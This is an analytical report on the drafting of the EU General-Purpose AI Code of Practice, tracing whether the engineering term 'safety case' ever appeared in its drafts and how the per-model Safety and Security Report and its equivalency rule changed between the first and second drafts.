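# The term "safety case" and the drafts of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

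## What a safety case is and what the Code had to specify

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that other firms build into their own products. A provider that signs the Code (a Signatory) can point to it to show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts began work on the Code in October 2024. The European Commission published three drafts and, in July 2025, the final text.

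For most providers, the Code covers documentation and copyright. Providers of the most capable models must do much more, including writing a document for each such model on its risks, the safeguards against them and the reasons for going ahead with it. This document is called the Safety and Security Model Report in the final text. Engineers in older safety-critical industries write a document with roughly the same purpose, called a safety case, and a common account of the Code holds that its drafters started with that term and later dropped it. Testing that account requires a definition of "safety case" strict enough that a document can fail to meet it, and some idea of how much the law had already settled before the drafters began.

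### The parts of a safety case

The relevant definition of a safety case comes from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-056. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) gives it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one stated use in one stated setting. A safety case therefore has four parts: a claim that the system is safe enough, evidence for the claim, an argument that connects the evidence to the claim, and the context of use to which the claim is limited.

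Tim Kelly's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) gives the example of an industrial press whose makers claim that its control logic is free of faults. They argue that the logic meets every safety requirement for the control system and contains none of the software hazards that the engineers identified. Nobody can check either claim directly, so the makers split both into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. One of these is that the press can close unintentionally after its point of no return (past which nobody can halt the stroke) only if a component has failed. The evidence for this claim is a fault tree, which traces the combinations of failures that could lead to the accident, and the results of tests for that hazard. The argument also needs context, which Kelly illustrates with a house brick, since almost anything is dangerous if someone uses it the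 wrong way. For the press, the context is the version of the control system, the job it does, and the list of hazards it is measured against.

Kelly calls absolute safety unobtainable, so a safety case has to persuade its reader that the system is safe enough when compared with some notion of tolerable risk. Without such a standard, there is no point at which the argument is complete. The Ministry's standard is that every identified risk must be tolerable and "As Low As Reasonably Practicable".

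A test report on the same press would contain only the bottom layer, which is the tests, their conditions and their outcomes. It would not explain why those were the right tests, or why passing them is enough to let someone put their hands near the machine. Kelly found that real safety cases often had the same flaw. They contained hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables, with so little to connect them to the safety objectives that the reader had to guess the argument. Under the Ministry's minimum list of evidence, a project team has to show that it met its safety requirements, and test results help with that. The team also has to show that the requirements were valid and that the assessment suited the equipment and the level of risk.

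People use "safety case" for both an argument and the document that presents it. The Ministry distinguishes the two. It uses "safety case" for the whole body of argument and evidence, which may not all be in one place, and "safety case report" for a summary of it at a given stage, such as before user trials or before the equipment enters service. Kelly points out that an organisation can have a document titled "Safety Case" and still have no safety case, if the document contains no compelling argument. Presumably a document with another title can also contain a complete safety argument. So searching the Code's drafts for the term is worthwhile but cannot settle what the drafters were asking providers to write.

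With a safety case, the operator must build the argument that its system is safe and present it to a third party such as a regulator. Under the older approach, an operator claimed safety by following the regulator's prescriptive rules. Kelly connects the spread of safety cases in Europe to accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail disaster. Both industries had safety standards, but designers and operators had failed to show that they had considered safety systematically.

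### The idea reaches advanced AI

That shift of burden is appealing in a field where nobody has reliable prescriptive rules. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues applied the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (March 2024), eight months before the first draft of the Code. They define a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This is a narrower claim than a press manufacturer has to defend, because it leaves out lesser harms. They intend safety cases to inform decisions to train a system as well as decisions to deploy it.

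They sort the possible arguments into four categories:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe.
- **Control:** the measures around the system are strong enough to prevent one.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could do the harm but will not.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge the system safe. Clymer and colleagues reserve this for a future in which AI systems are much more powerful.

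A developer can combine these arguments, but each needs its own kind of evidence. If a model fails a set of tests on weapons development, the failures support an inability argument, but the developer also has to show that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the ability, and that a model that fails these tests would fail at the real task. A control argument would also need evidence about the safeguards, such as how they held up when someone tried to get round them.

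### What the AI Act settled and what it left open

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, these are the most advanced models at a given time, or others with an equivalent impact. The Act's threshold for the most advanced models is 10^25 floating-point operations used in training. The Commission estimated that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros and that a handful of companies were developing these models.

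Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, paragraph 1, providers of these models must do the following:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of the model);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether the risks stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
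- track and document serious incidents, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, along with possible corrective measures;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection.

The four points mention documentation twice, for adversarial testing and for serious incidents, but neither mention requires the provider to draw a conclusion from what it documents. The points don't require a provider to explain in writing why its tests and mitigations, taken together, make a particular model safe enough to release, and they don't set a level at which a risk counts as acceptable. It seems fair to read "assess and mitigate" as requiring the provider to form some view about the risk that remains, since the duty would otherwise be hollow. But that reading doesn't require the provider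 to set out its view as an argument, model by model, for a regulator to read.

Article 53(1)(a) of the Act requires providers of all general-purpose models, except open-source models without systemic risk, to draw up technical documentation and keep it current. The documentation must include the training and testing process, the results of the model's evaluation, and at least the information in Annex XI. Providers must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The European Commission's *Article 53*, consolidated to July 2026, has the same wording for this duty as the text the drafters had in 2024.

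The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) goes through Section 1 of Annex XI item by item. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, distribution, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats and licence. It also covers the means of integrating the model into other systems, the training process, the data, the computing resources and the energy consumption. These items describe the model and contain no argument. Testing has its own row in the draft's table, tied to Article 53(1)(a) itself. Providers were to describe their tests and the results, "including if no testing is conducted". This is a thin test report, in the sense above, since a provider that had run no tests could apparently fill in the row by saying so.

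In Measure 21 of the first draft, the drafters told providers of models with systemic risk to keep the information in Section 2 of Annex XI in addition to their standing risk policy and the report on each model. They would probably not have listed the report separately if they had believed the annex already required it.

Article 56 is the legal basis for the Code. According to the Commission, a code of practice should detail how providers may comply with their obligations, at least those in Articles 53 and 55. It should not cover the Act's definitions, the thresholds for classifying models, enforcement or fines. *Recital 116* adds that codes should help establish a taxonomy of systemic risks and focus on specific measures for assessing and mitigating them. Neither passage mentions a safety argument.

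The European Commission accepted that a code can go beyond the Act's duties. Signatories might commit to document and report additional information, and to involve the AI Office and third parties throughout a model's life, so far as this is "considered necessary for providers to effectively comply" with the Act. A requirement to justify each model in writing has to meet that condition, and critics later argued that parts of the Code did not. The Commission's page dates from after the third draft, so it is evidence of the Commission's position in the spring of 2025 but a weaker guide to what the drafters understood when they started.

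Signing is optional, but the duties apply either way. A provider of a model with systemic risk that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. A Signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, though it is not legally presumed to have complied, and the AI Office may take its commitments into account in monitoring and in setting fines. The exact contents of the per-model document therefore have legal consequences for a Signatory, even though no article of the Act prescribes them.

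So the drafters had to decide for themselves whether to ask for a justification of each model, what it should contain and what to call it. One available term was "safety case", which engineers had used for decades and which had recently been applied to AI. But a safety case requires an explicit argument, and Article 55 does not state that requirement.

### Who wrote the drafts and how comments reached them

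According to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the AI Office first leaned towards drafting the Code in private, but opened the process after public and political pressure. The Office appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs ("the Chairs") to lead four working groups. Its stated criteria were expertise, experience, independence (including having no financial interests), and gender and geographic diversity.

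Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical risk mitigation, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. There were also eight vice-chairs. In the first draft, the per-model report was among the technical mitigation measures, the subject of Bengio's group, but the chairs and vice-chairs of all three safety groups signed that part of the text.

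Comments came in by several routes. The best documented is written feedback, for which the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has the fullest count:

| Round of written feedback | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Opening consultation, closed September 2024 | 427 |
| Survey on the first draft | 354 |
| Survey on the second draft | 336 |

The Chairs took comments on the drafts from participants and observers of the Code's Plenary, a body of around 1,000 stakeholders. Participants and observers had two weeks to comment on the first draft.

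Model providers also had their own workshops. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates one to 23 October 2024, three weeks before anyone outside the process saw a draft. The companies that would have to write the per-model document could therefore speak early and directly to the people drafting the Code. The European Commission's announcement of the second draft, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), promised all Plenary participants the minutes of the workshops. The Chairs also met national representatives on the European AI Board and members of the European Parliament.

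The AI Office's influence is harder to trace. In the opening statement to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the Chairs acknowledged "organisational support and legal advice from the AI Office". They left that item out of the matching list in the third draft, but the omission alone is no reason to think the advice stopped.

Many people submitted comments, but the counts are little evidence of whose comments influenced the drafts. In March 2025 the Chairs credited the feedback with "substantial changes", but their opening statement does not link any change to a particular submission. Showing that a particular objection changed the per-model document requires more specific evidence, such as a reason stated by the Chairs or a close match between a commenter's request and the next draft. Even a close match is weaker evidence than it looks when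 several commenters, and possibly the AI Office's lawyers, were pressing for the same change.

The Chairs worked against a statutory deadline. The Act called for codes of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, and if no adequate code existed by then the Commission could lay down common rules itself. The four texts appeared as follows:

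- **14 November 2024, first draft.** The Chairs called it "light in detail" and scattered open questions through it. Written comments closed on 28 November.
- **19 December 2024, second draft.** A European Commission timeline has the survey opening the same day and the working groups meeting in the week of 13 January 2025.
- **March 2025, third draft.** It had 2 commitments for providers of general-purpose models and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk. Written comments closed on 30 March.
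- **July 2025, final text.** It came out some two months after the statutory deadline, in three chapters that Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists as Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The Model Report belongs to the Safety and Security chapter.

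## Whether the published drafts ever used the term "safety case"

The first two drafts of the Code do not contain the term "safety case", in the singular or the plural. They also do not contain "assurance case", a broader term that also covers arguments about security or reliability. "Safety case" does not appear in the recitals or the ten Commitments of the final safety text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The counts below exclude words inside diagrams.

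| Text | Part counted | "Safety case(s)" | "Assurance case" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Whole text | 0 | 0 |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Whole text | 0 | 0 |
| Final text, July 2025 | Safety and Security chapter, recitals and Commitments 1 to 10 | 0 | 0 |

This is enough to reject the common account as a description of the published drafts. If the drafters had started with "safety case" and dropped it later, the term would be in the first draft, but there they call the document a "Safety and Security Report" throughout. The count does not cover the third draft of March 2025, or the glossary and appendices of the final chapter. Finding the term there would mean that the drafters adopted it late, which is not what the common account claims.

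### The closest wording

The word "assurance" appears in all three texts, but never refers to an argument that a model is safe. In the European Commission's first draft, it mostly concerns outside checks. Providers would get assurance about their security from accredited reviews and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Independent experts would also test a model before deployment, partly "to provide assurance to external actors". That assurance would come from the experts' own tests, whereas in a safety case the provider makes the argument and outsiders examine it.

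By the European Commission's second draft, "assurance" had also taken on a meaning from corporate auditing. The drafters asked providers to separate the people whose work may create systemic risk from those who oversee and support the assessment of that risk, and both from those who give "independent assurance" that the assessment is adequate. For larger companies, they pointed to the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines model, which divides responsibilities in a similar way. Samwald and colleagues kept this arrangement in the final text, where someone such as a chief audit executive reports to the board on whether the company's risk processes are adequate. A safety case, by contrast, is about one system and is often written for a regulator.

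Both the second draft and the final text also list "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" on a model's behaviour as an example mitigation, alongside filtering the training data and limiting access to vetted users. Such a guarantee would be strong evidence in a safety case if a provider could produce one, but providers are free to leave it out because it is only an example.

One line in the first draft's drafting plan is closer to the reasoning behind safety cases. To show how the Code could be stricter about graver risks, the Chairs suggested attaching several Key Performance Indicators (KPIs, measurable targets) to a measure on a severe risk, so that a provider would have to mitigate the risk or "robustly demonstrate an extremely rare likelihood" of its happening. This puts the burden of proof on the provider, as a safety case does. But the line was guidance for the people writing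 the Code, and the Chairs had in mind a set of indicators more than a written argument. The second draft repeated the line almost word for word.

The closest match is in the second draft, where Measure 5.3 calls for a "clear chain of reasoning" between the evidence in a Model Report and the provider's safety and security claims. This covers three of the four parts of a safety case: the claim, the evidence and the argument. The first draft has no equivalent sentence. The wording therefore moved towards safety cases between November and December 2024, whereas the common account would suggest it moved away.

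The drafters settled on the word "justification" for this kind of reasoning. It was marginal in the first draft, where they used the verb "justify" for risk assessment that would be sufficient to support deployment, and for any cost-benefit analysis a provider relied on to proceed. In the second draft, providers had to justify their risk tiers, their mitigations, their decisions to deploy and, in most cases, their choice of outside evaluators. Under the final text, providers must give a "detailed justification" of why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. An engineer could reasonably call that the argument of a safety case, and a reader could easily recognise the idea, supply the term "safety case", and later remember it as the drafters' own.

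### Where the drafters took their vocabulary from

In both of the first two drafts, the Chairs gave terms in the Code the same meaning as identical terms in the AI Act, unless the context or a definition indicated otherwise. None of the Act's articles that they reproduced in those drafts contains the term "safety case". This default made the Act's language the easier choice, but the Chairs could still use other terms, such as "Safety and Security Framework", which they coined or borrowed from elsewhere.

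Several changes between the two drafts brought the wording closer to that of the Act. The European Commission's first draft required providers to run "best-in-class" evaluations. The second changed this to "state-of-the-art", which matches the wording of Article 55. The Chairs had also listed the growth of "the AI safety ecosystem" among their drafting principles. A month later, they changed this phrase to "the ecosystem for safe, human centric and trustworthy AI", which is close to the Act's statement of its purpose.

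There is little evidence that the drafters made that last change to distance the Code from the AI safety field. Clymer and colleagues wrote about safety cases as a way to prevent AI catastrophes, and drafters who wanted that distance might well have avoided the field's terms. But in the European Commission's second draft, an evaluation method counts as state of the art if "the majority of AI safety researchers" would accept it as among the best, and Samwald and colleagues included a "Principle of Innovation in AI Safety and Security" in the final recitals. The drafters seem to have been aligning some phrases with the Act, and they kept much of the field's language.

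In a note on Commitments 7 to 9 of the second draft, the Chairs wrote that their primary goal had been to align the risk assessment measures closely with existing risk management standards. They therefore divided risk assessment into identifying risks, analysing them, and evaluating whether they are acceptable. For security, they cited standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and the security levels developed by RAND, an American research organisation. They did not cite Defence Standard 00-056 or any other safety case standard.

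The Chairs' choice of risk management standards may be the simplest explanation for the missing term. These standards describe a process, which naturally leads to a report on its results. People who write a safety case start from the claim they want to defend and work back to the evidence it needs. A team that built its text around the process would have had less use for the engineering term "safety case", even when it wanted some of the same reasoning. The Chairs' note does not make this connection, so it remains an inference.

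Existing company practice may have had an influence too. Developers were already publishing "model cards" and "system cards", which describe a model and its test results. In the first draft, the Chairs called this a "common practice" and asked how much of a burden it would be to publish the Safety and Security Reports as well. They were thinking of the new document partly as something similar to these cards, which companies did not call safety cases.

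### Whether the term was within the drafters' reach

Clymer and colleagues had published before the drafting began, so the drafters could have used the term. The people involved also stayed the same, so a change in the team cannot explain any change in the wording. All nine people named on the final chapter, including Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group, had signed the corresponding part of the first draft.

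Under Article 56(1) of the Act, the drafters of a code must take international approaches into account. At the end of the European Commission's first draft, the Chairs named some of those they had used: the G7 Code of Conduct, the Bletchley Declaration, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (voluntary pledges by AI companies, connected with the 2024 summit in Seoul) and the output of government and standards bodies. They called the Act the most important input. The list does not link any phrase in the draft to any of these sources.

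The second draft contains one traceable borrowing from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Measure 13.4, which cites Outcome 3.VIII of the Commitments, would have providers disclose whether outside actors, such as governments, have any input into decisions to develop or deploy a model. The matching measure in the first draft had mentioned decisions that would "require authorisation" from external actors, including the AI Office. After feedback, the Chairs clarified that they were asking only for transparency and that providers did not need anyone's authorisation. The borrowing concerns who takes part in a decision and does not address how a provider should argue that its model is safe.

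### What the Chairs explained, and what stayed private

The Chairs publicly discussed their choice of words. In the opening statement to the European Commission's second draft, they described communicating their "motivations and reasoning" as a central priority, and they attached notes on the changes to most of the safety Commitments. In one note, they explain why they renamed the Safety and Security Report. In another, they say they adopted "management body" because it was established usage, for example in the EU's Digital Services Act. In the first draft, they had asked readers whether "severity" was the right word for levels of risk, since it could cause confusion with the definition of risk as probability combined with severity. The second draft uses "risk tiers" instead.

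None of these notes mentions safety cases. This suggests that the published drafts did not use the term, because the note on the renamed report would have been the obvious place to record "safety case" as an earlier name. It is much weaker evidence about private drafts. The notes compare the second draft with the first, so the Chairs would have had no reason to mention any term they had tried and abandoned before November.

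The drafters worked out of public view for a few weeks before the first draft came out. During those weeks they held the workshop with model providers, and they later listed the responses from it among the inputs to that draft. An early working version could have contained "safety case", and a provider, a Commission lawyer or one of the drafters could have objected to it. The published texts are equally compatible with that and with nobody having suggested the term.

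The Chairs had only three weeks between the close of comments on the first draft and the publication of the second. They warned that, with so little time, some passages might be unchanged only because they had not yet got to them. The absence of "safety case" from the second draft is therefore poor evidence that they considered and rejected the term.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced more working group discussions and separate workshops for model providers and member state representatives. The Chairs also planned to invite civil society organisations and companies that build on the models. The final text came out about four months after the third draft, and any of these groups could have raised the term "safety case" in that time.

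Showing that the drafters dropped "safety case" in private would require evidence from inside the process, such as a working draft that contains the term, minutes of a meeting that discussed it, or a drafter's first-hand account. The evidence would also have to show that the drafters had used the term as a name for the Safety and Security Report. A participant who said "safety case" in a workshop may only have been describing, in familiar words, what the report was supposed to do.

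## The first draft, November 2024: the Safety and Security Report

Measure 13 of the European Commission's first draft sets out the rules for the Safety and Security Report (SSR) in about a page. A Signatory would have to write a report for every model with systemic risk that it developed, at "appropriate decision points" in the model's life. It would describe its assessments of the model's risks and safeguards in the report, and use the report as the basis for any decision to develop or deploy the model.

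The measure covered models that a company "develops", so as worded it would apply to a model still in training or one that the company used only in-house. The Chairs did not list the decision points, but other measures give some idea of them. During training, a provider would update an unfinished version of the report at regular milestones, such as each fourfold increase in the computing power used for the model. After release, it would rerun the relevant tests and update the report at least every six months, or sooner if circumstances changed or it had reason to doubt its earlier results.

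The report depended on a second document, the Safety and Security Framework, which was the provider's standing policy for all such models. In the Framework, the provider would explain how its models could lead to a systemic risk, sort their dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity, and match each tier to safeguards. The provider would apply this policy to one model in the SSR.

### The contents of the report

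Under Sub-Measure 13.1, the report's detail, timing and outside scrutiny would be proportionate to the severity of the model's risks. The preamble to the safety rules added that a provider had less need for comprehensive measures if its new model would probably have the same capabilities as models already deployed safely.

This would spare providers a full investigation of every minor variant, but the depth of a provider's report would depend on tiers that the provider itself defined and assigned to its model. A provider that underestimated a risk would have to write only a shorter report, with less outside scrutiny, so the mistake would be harder to find. The Chairs knew that the tiers were unsettled and asked readers whether a standard was already forming. CSIS pointed out that people in aviation, energy and telecoms know what level of risk is intolerable and can measure it, but the field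 of advanced AI is still too young for that.

Sub-Measures 13.2 to 13.4 cover results. A provider would report its risk assessment both before and after adding safeguards. For example, testers might get useful help with a cyberattack in 40 of 100 attempts without safeguards and in 2 of 100 with them. The first figure indicates the risk if somebody removes the safeguards or steals the model, and the second indicates the risk that remains in normal use.

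The provider would also report how well its safety and security mitigations had worked, with separate results for each. Safety mitigations reduce harm from the model's use. They include changes to the model's behaviour, protections around it in a finished product, and tools that help others defend themselves. Security mitigations protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, through measures such as access controls and screening for insider threats. They would not be required for weights that the provider had released openly.

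Under Sub-Measure 13.5, the SSR would include any cost-benefit analysis that the provider had used to justify a deployment. Sub-Measure 13.6 required enough scientific detail for an independent expert to assess the methods behind the results and analysis. Without that detail, a reader of the cyberattack example could not tell how skilled the testers were or how much time they had. Sub-Measure 13.7 called for a review of all this material, with the results of the review included in the report. The reviewers could be employees of the provider, except at higher levels of severity, where they had to come from outside.

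### From the report to a decision

Under Measure 14, a Signatory would set up a process for deciding whether to proceed with a model, describe the process in its Framework, and base the decision on the results and analysis in the SSR. It would use the results obtained with the safeguards in place. The Signatory would also have to specify the conditions under which it would stop developing or deploying a model, withdraw it from use, or delete it.

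Sub-Measures 14.1 and 14.2 both place the stopping conditions in the Framework, although DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) put them in the SSR. The location matters because a provider that writes these conditions into a general policy has to commit to them before it sees how a particular model performs. The provider could revise the policy later, but the revision could be compared with the earlier version.

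A provider that met one of its own stopping conditions could still continue if it improved the safeguards or presented a cost-benefit analysis that was rigorous enough for the severity of the risk. The cost-benefit option is hard to reconcile with Measure 12, under which the Framework's safeguards must at least be designed to keep systemic risks below an intolerable level. The Chairs did not say whether a model whose risks exceeded that level could proceed because its benefits were large. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's standard for safety cases, it could not, because every identified risk must be tolerable.

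Measure 14 required a provider to have a rule for stopping, but it also left the content of that rule largely to the provider. ALLAI (2024), a Dutch civil society organisation, wanted a firmer rule that would oblige providers to decide against further development or deployment when their system posed a systemic risk. Taken literally, that could rule out most of the models that the safety measures were written for.

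Under Sub-Measure 14.3, a provider would state in its Framework when a decision would have input from external actors, including the AI Office, or require their authorisation. This gave the Office no veto of its own, because the provider would determine when authorisation applied. But a company could easily read the sub-measure as a hint that it ought to ask the Office.

### Who would read it

The SSR had three sets of readers outside the company: independent experts, the AI Office and the public.

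Measure 17 required providers to enable independent expert assessment throughout a model's life, as appropriate, and especially at high tiers of severity. Before deployment, providers would have to ensure "sufficient" independent testing by the AI Office or other suitable evaluators. After deployment, they would enable further tests, for example by giving researchers access and promising not to retaliate against legitimate research. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* argued that this went beyond the Act, which mentions external testing only as one option.

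Measure 17 mostly concerned the model, and it listed expert review of the SSR itself only as something that an assessment "may also involve". Sub-Measure 13.7 contained the firmer requirement for outsiders to check the report's contents, but it applied only at higher levels of severity. The Chairs asked who would count as an appropriate evaluator, given how immature the industry was. CSIS also noted that independent experts were scarce, so a strict rule might have been difficult to follow.

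Under Sub-Measure 20.3, providers would send SSRs to the AI Office before making the decisions the reports concerned, in particular before placing a new model on the market. This would let the Office raise concerns while the provider could still act on them. However, the Chairs set no minimum notice period, so a provider could apparently comply by sending the report the evening before a release. They also did not say what the Office should do with the report or require the provider to wait for a reply.

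Under Measure 22, providers would publish both the Framework and the SSRs. The stated aim was to help the public, the AI Office and companies that build on the models understand and reduce systemic risks while the science of assessing them was young. Providers could redact information whose release would substantially increase systemic risk. They could also redact sensitive commercial information if the damage from disclosing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. The Chairs did not name anyone else to make that judgement, so presumably each provider would decide for itself.

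The draft was also unclear about how the published SSRs would fit with the rest of the Code. CDT Europe (2024), a civil society organisation in Brussels, wanted companies that build on a model to receive the details of the model's tests. It thought the drafters might have meant the published SSRs to provide these details, but could not tell from the text.

### The equivalency rule

Sub-Measure 13.8, "Equivalency", required any SSR that a provider shared with the AI Office to be "the same as what is used internally" for a development or deployment decision.

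The rule addressed a problem that accuracy requirements can miss. A company's safety team might report to its executives that a model passed the cyberattack tests, but that the testers ran out of time and two of them expect a longer test to go worse. The compliance team might then write to the regulator that the model passed, and describe the tests correctly. Both documents would be accurate, but only the executives would learn about the doubts. Under the equivalency rule, the company could not use one document for its decision and send the regulator another, so the AI Office would also learn about the testers' doubts.

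The AI Act gives partial protection against this. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A report that left out the testers' doubts might well count as incomplete. But *Article 91* connects these fines to formal requests for information, which must specify what the Commission wants. It is less clear that they would apply to a report that a Signatory sent unprompted under a voluntary code. The Commission could also request the internal document, but it would first need some reason to think a different version existed, and by then the model might be on the market.

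The rule also relied on two other provisions. Measure 13 made the SSR the basis of the provider's decision, so that a provider could not send the AI Office its SSR and then decide on some other basis. Sub-Measure 20.3 ensured that the Office received the report before the decision. Together, the three provisions would have let the Office see the basis for a decision in advance, without giving it a vote.

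A determined company could probably have worked around this rule. The phrase "what is used internally" leaves unclear whether slides, emails or a spoken briefing count. The rule would also arguably have made internal reports worse, because people write more cautiously when they know an enforcement authority will read them, and the frank discussion might have moved to channels that leave no record. I expect some of this would have happened at any company with good lawyers. Even so, to hide something, a provider would have had to base its own decision on a weaker document, which is a real disadvantage when the decision is about a dangerous model. ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, asked for the rule's deletion, and the rule was gone from the second draft, five weeks after the first.

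### The missing claim

The AI Office would have seen what the decision-makers saw, but it might not have learned why they made their decision. The SSR was an input to the decision, and no provision required the provider to record its reasons afterwards.

A safety case also comes before the decision, but it contains a conclusion for the decision-makers to accept or reject. None of the eight sub-measures required such a conclusion. In the cyberattack example, a provider would report the fall from 40 successes to 2, the methods behind both numbers, the strength of the safeguards and the outcome of a review. It would not have to state that the model was safe enough to release, or explain why 2 in 100 was low enough or why these tests were a good guide to what real attackers could do.

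The SSR would have covered evidence best of the four parts of a safety case. It would also have covered some of the context, because providers had to test models in settings that matched their planned use and in settings that brought out their greatest potential for harm. The claim and the argument were missing. Measures 13 and 14 do mention "analysis", which a conscientious provider might have taken to include an argument. But a provider could have analysed its test results without connecting them to a conclusion about safety.

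A reader could have pieced together an argument from the SSR and the Framework. The SSR would show how dangerous the model's capabilities were and how well its safeguards worked, and the Framework would show which safeguards the model's tier required. If the safeguards met those requirements, the reader could infer that the risk was below the intolerable level. Kelly had criticised real safety cases for leaving readers to construct the argument themselves. The argument would also hold only if the Framework had matched the right safeguards to each tier. Providers had to assess the adequacy of the Framework as a whole every year, but that assessment might not cover whether it suited a particular new model.

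The cost-benefit provision makes the gap look stranger, because it might require a written justification for continuing only when a model had met a stopping condition. Providers could release a model that had met none on the strength of its results alone. So the draft came closest to requiring a written argument for models that had done badly, and even that argument would be that the benefits were worth the risk.

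CDT Europe noticed a similar weakness in the separate documentation for companies that build on a model. It wrote that test results have limited value without more context, and asked providers to explain why they chose particular tests and to state any known limitations. The SSR would have covered limitations better, because Signatories had to report the uncertainty of their results and the limits of their methods whenever they shared evaluation results with the AI Office or the public. Reasons for choosing a test are part of a safety argument, but they do not amount to a claim that the model is safe.

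It is hard to know whether the Chairs left out the claim on purpose. They attached open questions to many parts of the draft, including one on how to tell whether an evaluation had been thorough enough, but none to Measures 13 or 14. They may have been satisfied with the two measures, or they may just not have got far with them. Measure 13 had no Key Performance Indicators yet, and the feedback form that ACT filled in has a box under each sub-measure for suggesting one. A commenter could have used any of those boxes to propose that providers state and defend a safety claim.

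## The second draft, December 2024: a new name, a chain of reasoning and the end of the equivalency rule

The European Commission's survey on the first draft gave commenters little room to argue for a safety claim or anything else. The completed form that ACT published shows that respondents chose one of four ratings for every measure and sub-measure: remove it entirely, edit or clarify it substantially, edit or clarify it lightly, or leave it close to how it stood. They could then explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose a KPI in three text boxes. Each box allowed 2,000 characters for transparency and copyright, but only 500, or roughly 80 words, for individual measures on systemic risk, including everything on the Safety and Security Report (SSR).

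In eighty words, a respondent could say that a rule should be removed and give one reason, but could hardly propose how a provider should argue that its model is safe. A few general questions at the end of each part allowed longer answers. Respondents could also upload documents, but the Commission asked them to repeat the contents in the boxes so that the Chairs would engage with them.

Each organisation could send only one answer, and the Commission promised to keep the answers confidential. The public record is therefore limited to what respondents chose to publish, probably a small part of the 354 submissions. It shows what some respondents wanted, but not how many others agreed.

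### What the published replies asked for

Most of ACT's comments on Measure 13, which set out the SSR, were about trade secrets, and it pasted the same paragraph under four of the eight sub-measures. It was more specific about two others, calling the scientific detail required by Sub-Measure 13.6 an "untenable" burden and the equivalency rule in 13.8 "completely unnecessary". It thought nobody should have to give internal decision-making information to a government body, particularly one with enforcement powers.

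ACT also wanted the Chairs to delete Measure 14, on development and deployment decisions, although it thought it "generally helpful" for a Framework to describe how a company makes such decisions. It argued that a company could not list every reason for stopping without predicting the future, and that the AI Office should not imply that companies should consult it. The first argument seems weak, because a list of stopping conditions can be useful without being complete.

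In *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, and Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, went further than ACT on the SSR itself. They found its purpose sensible but could not tell when or why providers were supposed to publish it, and they worried that a second set of documents would cause confusion and duplication. They suggested dropping the SSR and having companies periodically update their Frameworks with what they had learned. That would have saved work, but a Framework covers all of a provider's models, so the provider might not have had to justify in any document its release of a particular model.

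They wanted companies to publish their Frameworks and the AI Office to report how often, and why, it let companies redact information.

A third set of comments comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. ACM's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025) addresses the second draft. It also reviews twelve recommendations on the first draft and counts eight as adopted. One of the four that were not adopted concerned Measure 14. ACM had pointed out that "deployment", in the Act, suggests someone building a model into a working system, and that the drafters meant "release".

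| Request | Made by | What the Chairs did in the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the equivalency rule | ACT | Deleted it |
| Delete the duty to give scientific detail | ACT | Kept a narrower version |
| Accept model cards or system cards as publication | ACT | Accepted them |
| Delete the measure on decisions | ACT | Kept and expanded it |
| Oblige providers to stop if a system poses a systemic risk | ALLAI | Did not adopt this, but removed the cost-benefit route to proceeding |
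| Drop the per-model report | Brundage and Ball | Kept it under a new name |
| Write "release" instead of "deployment" | ACM | Kept "deployment" |

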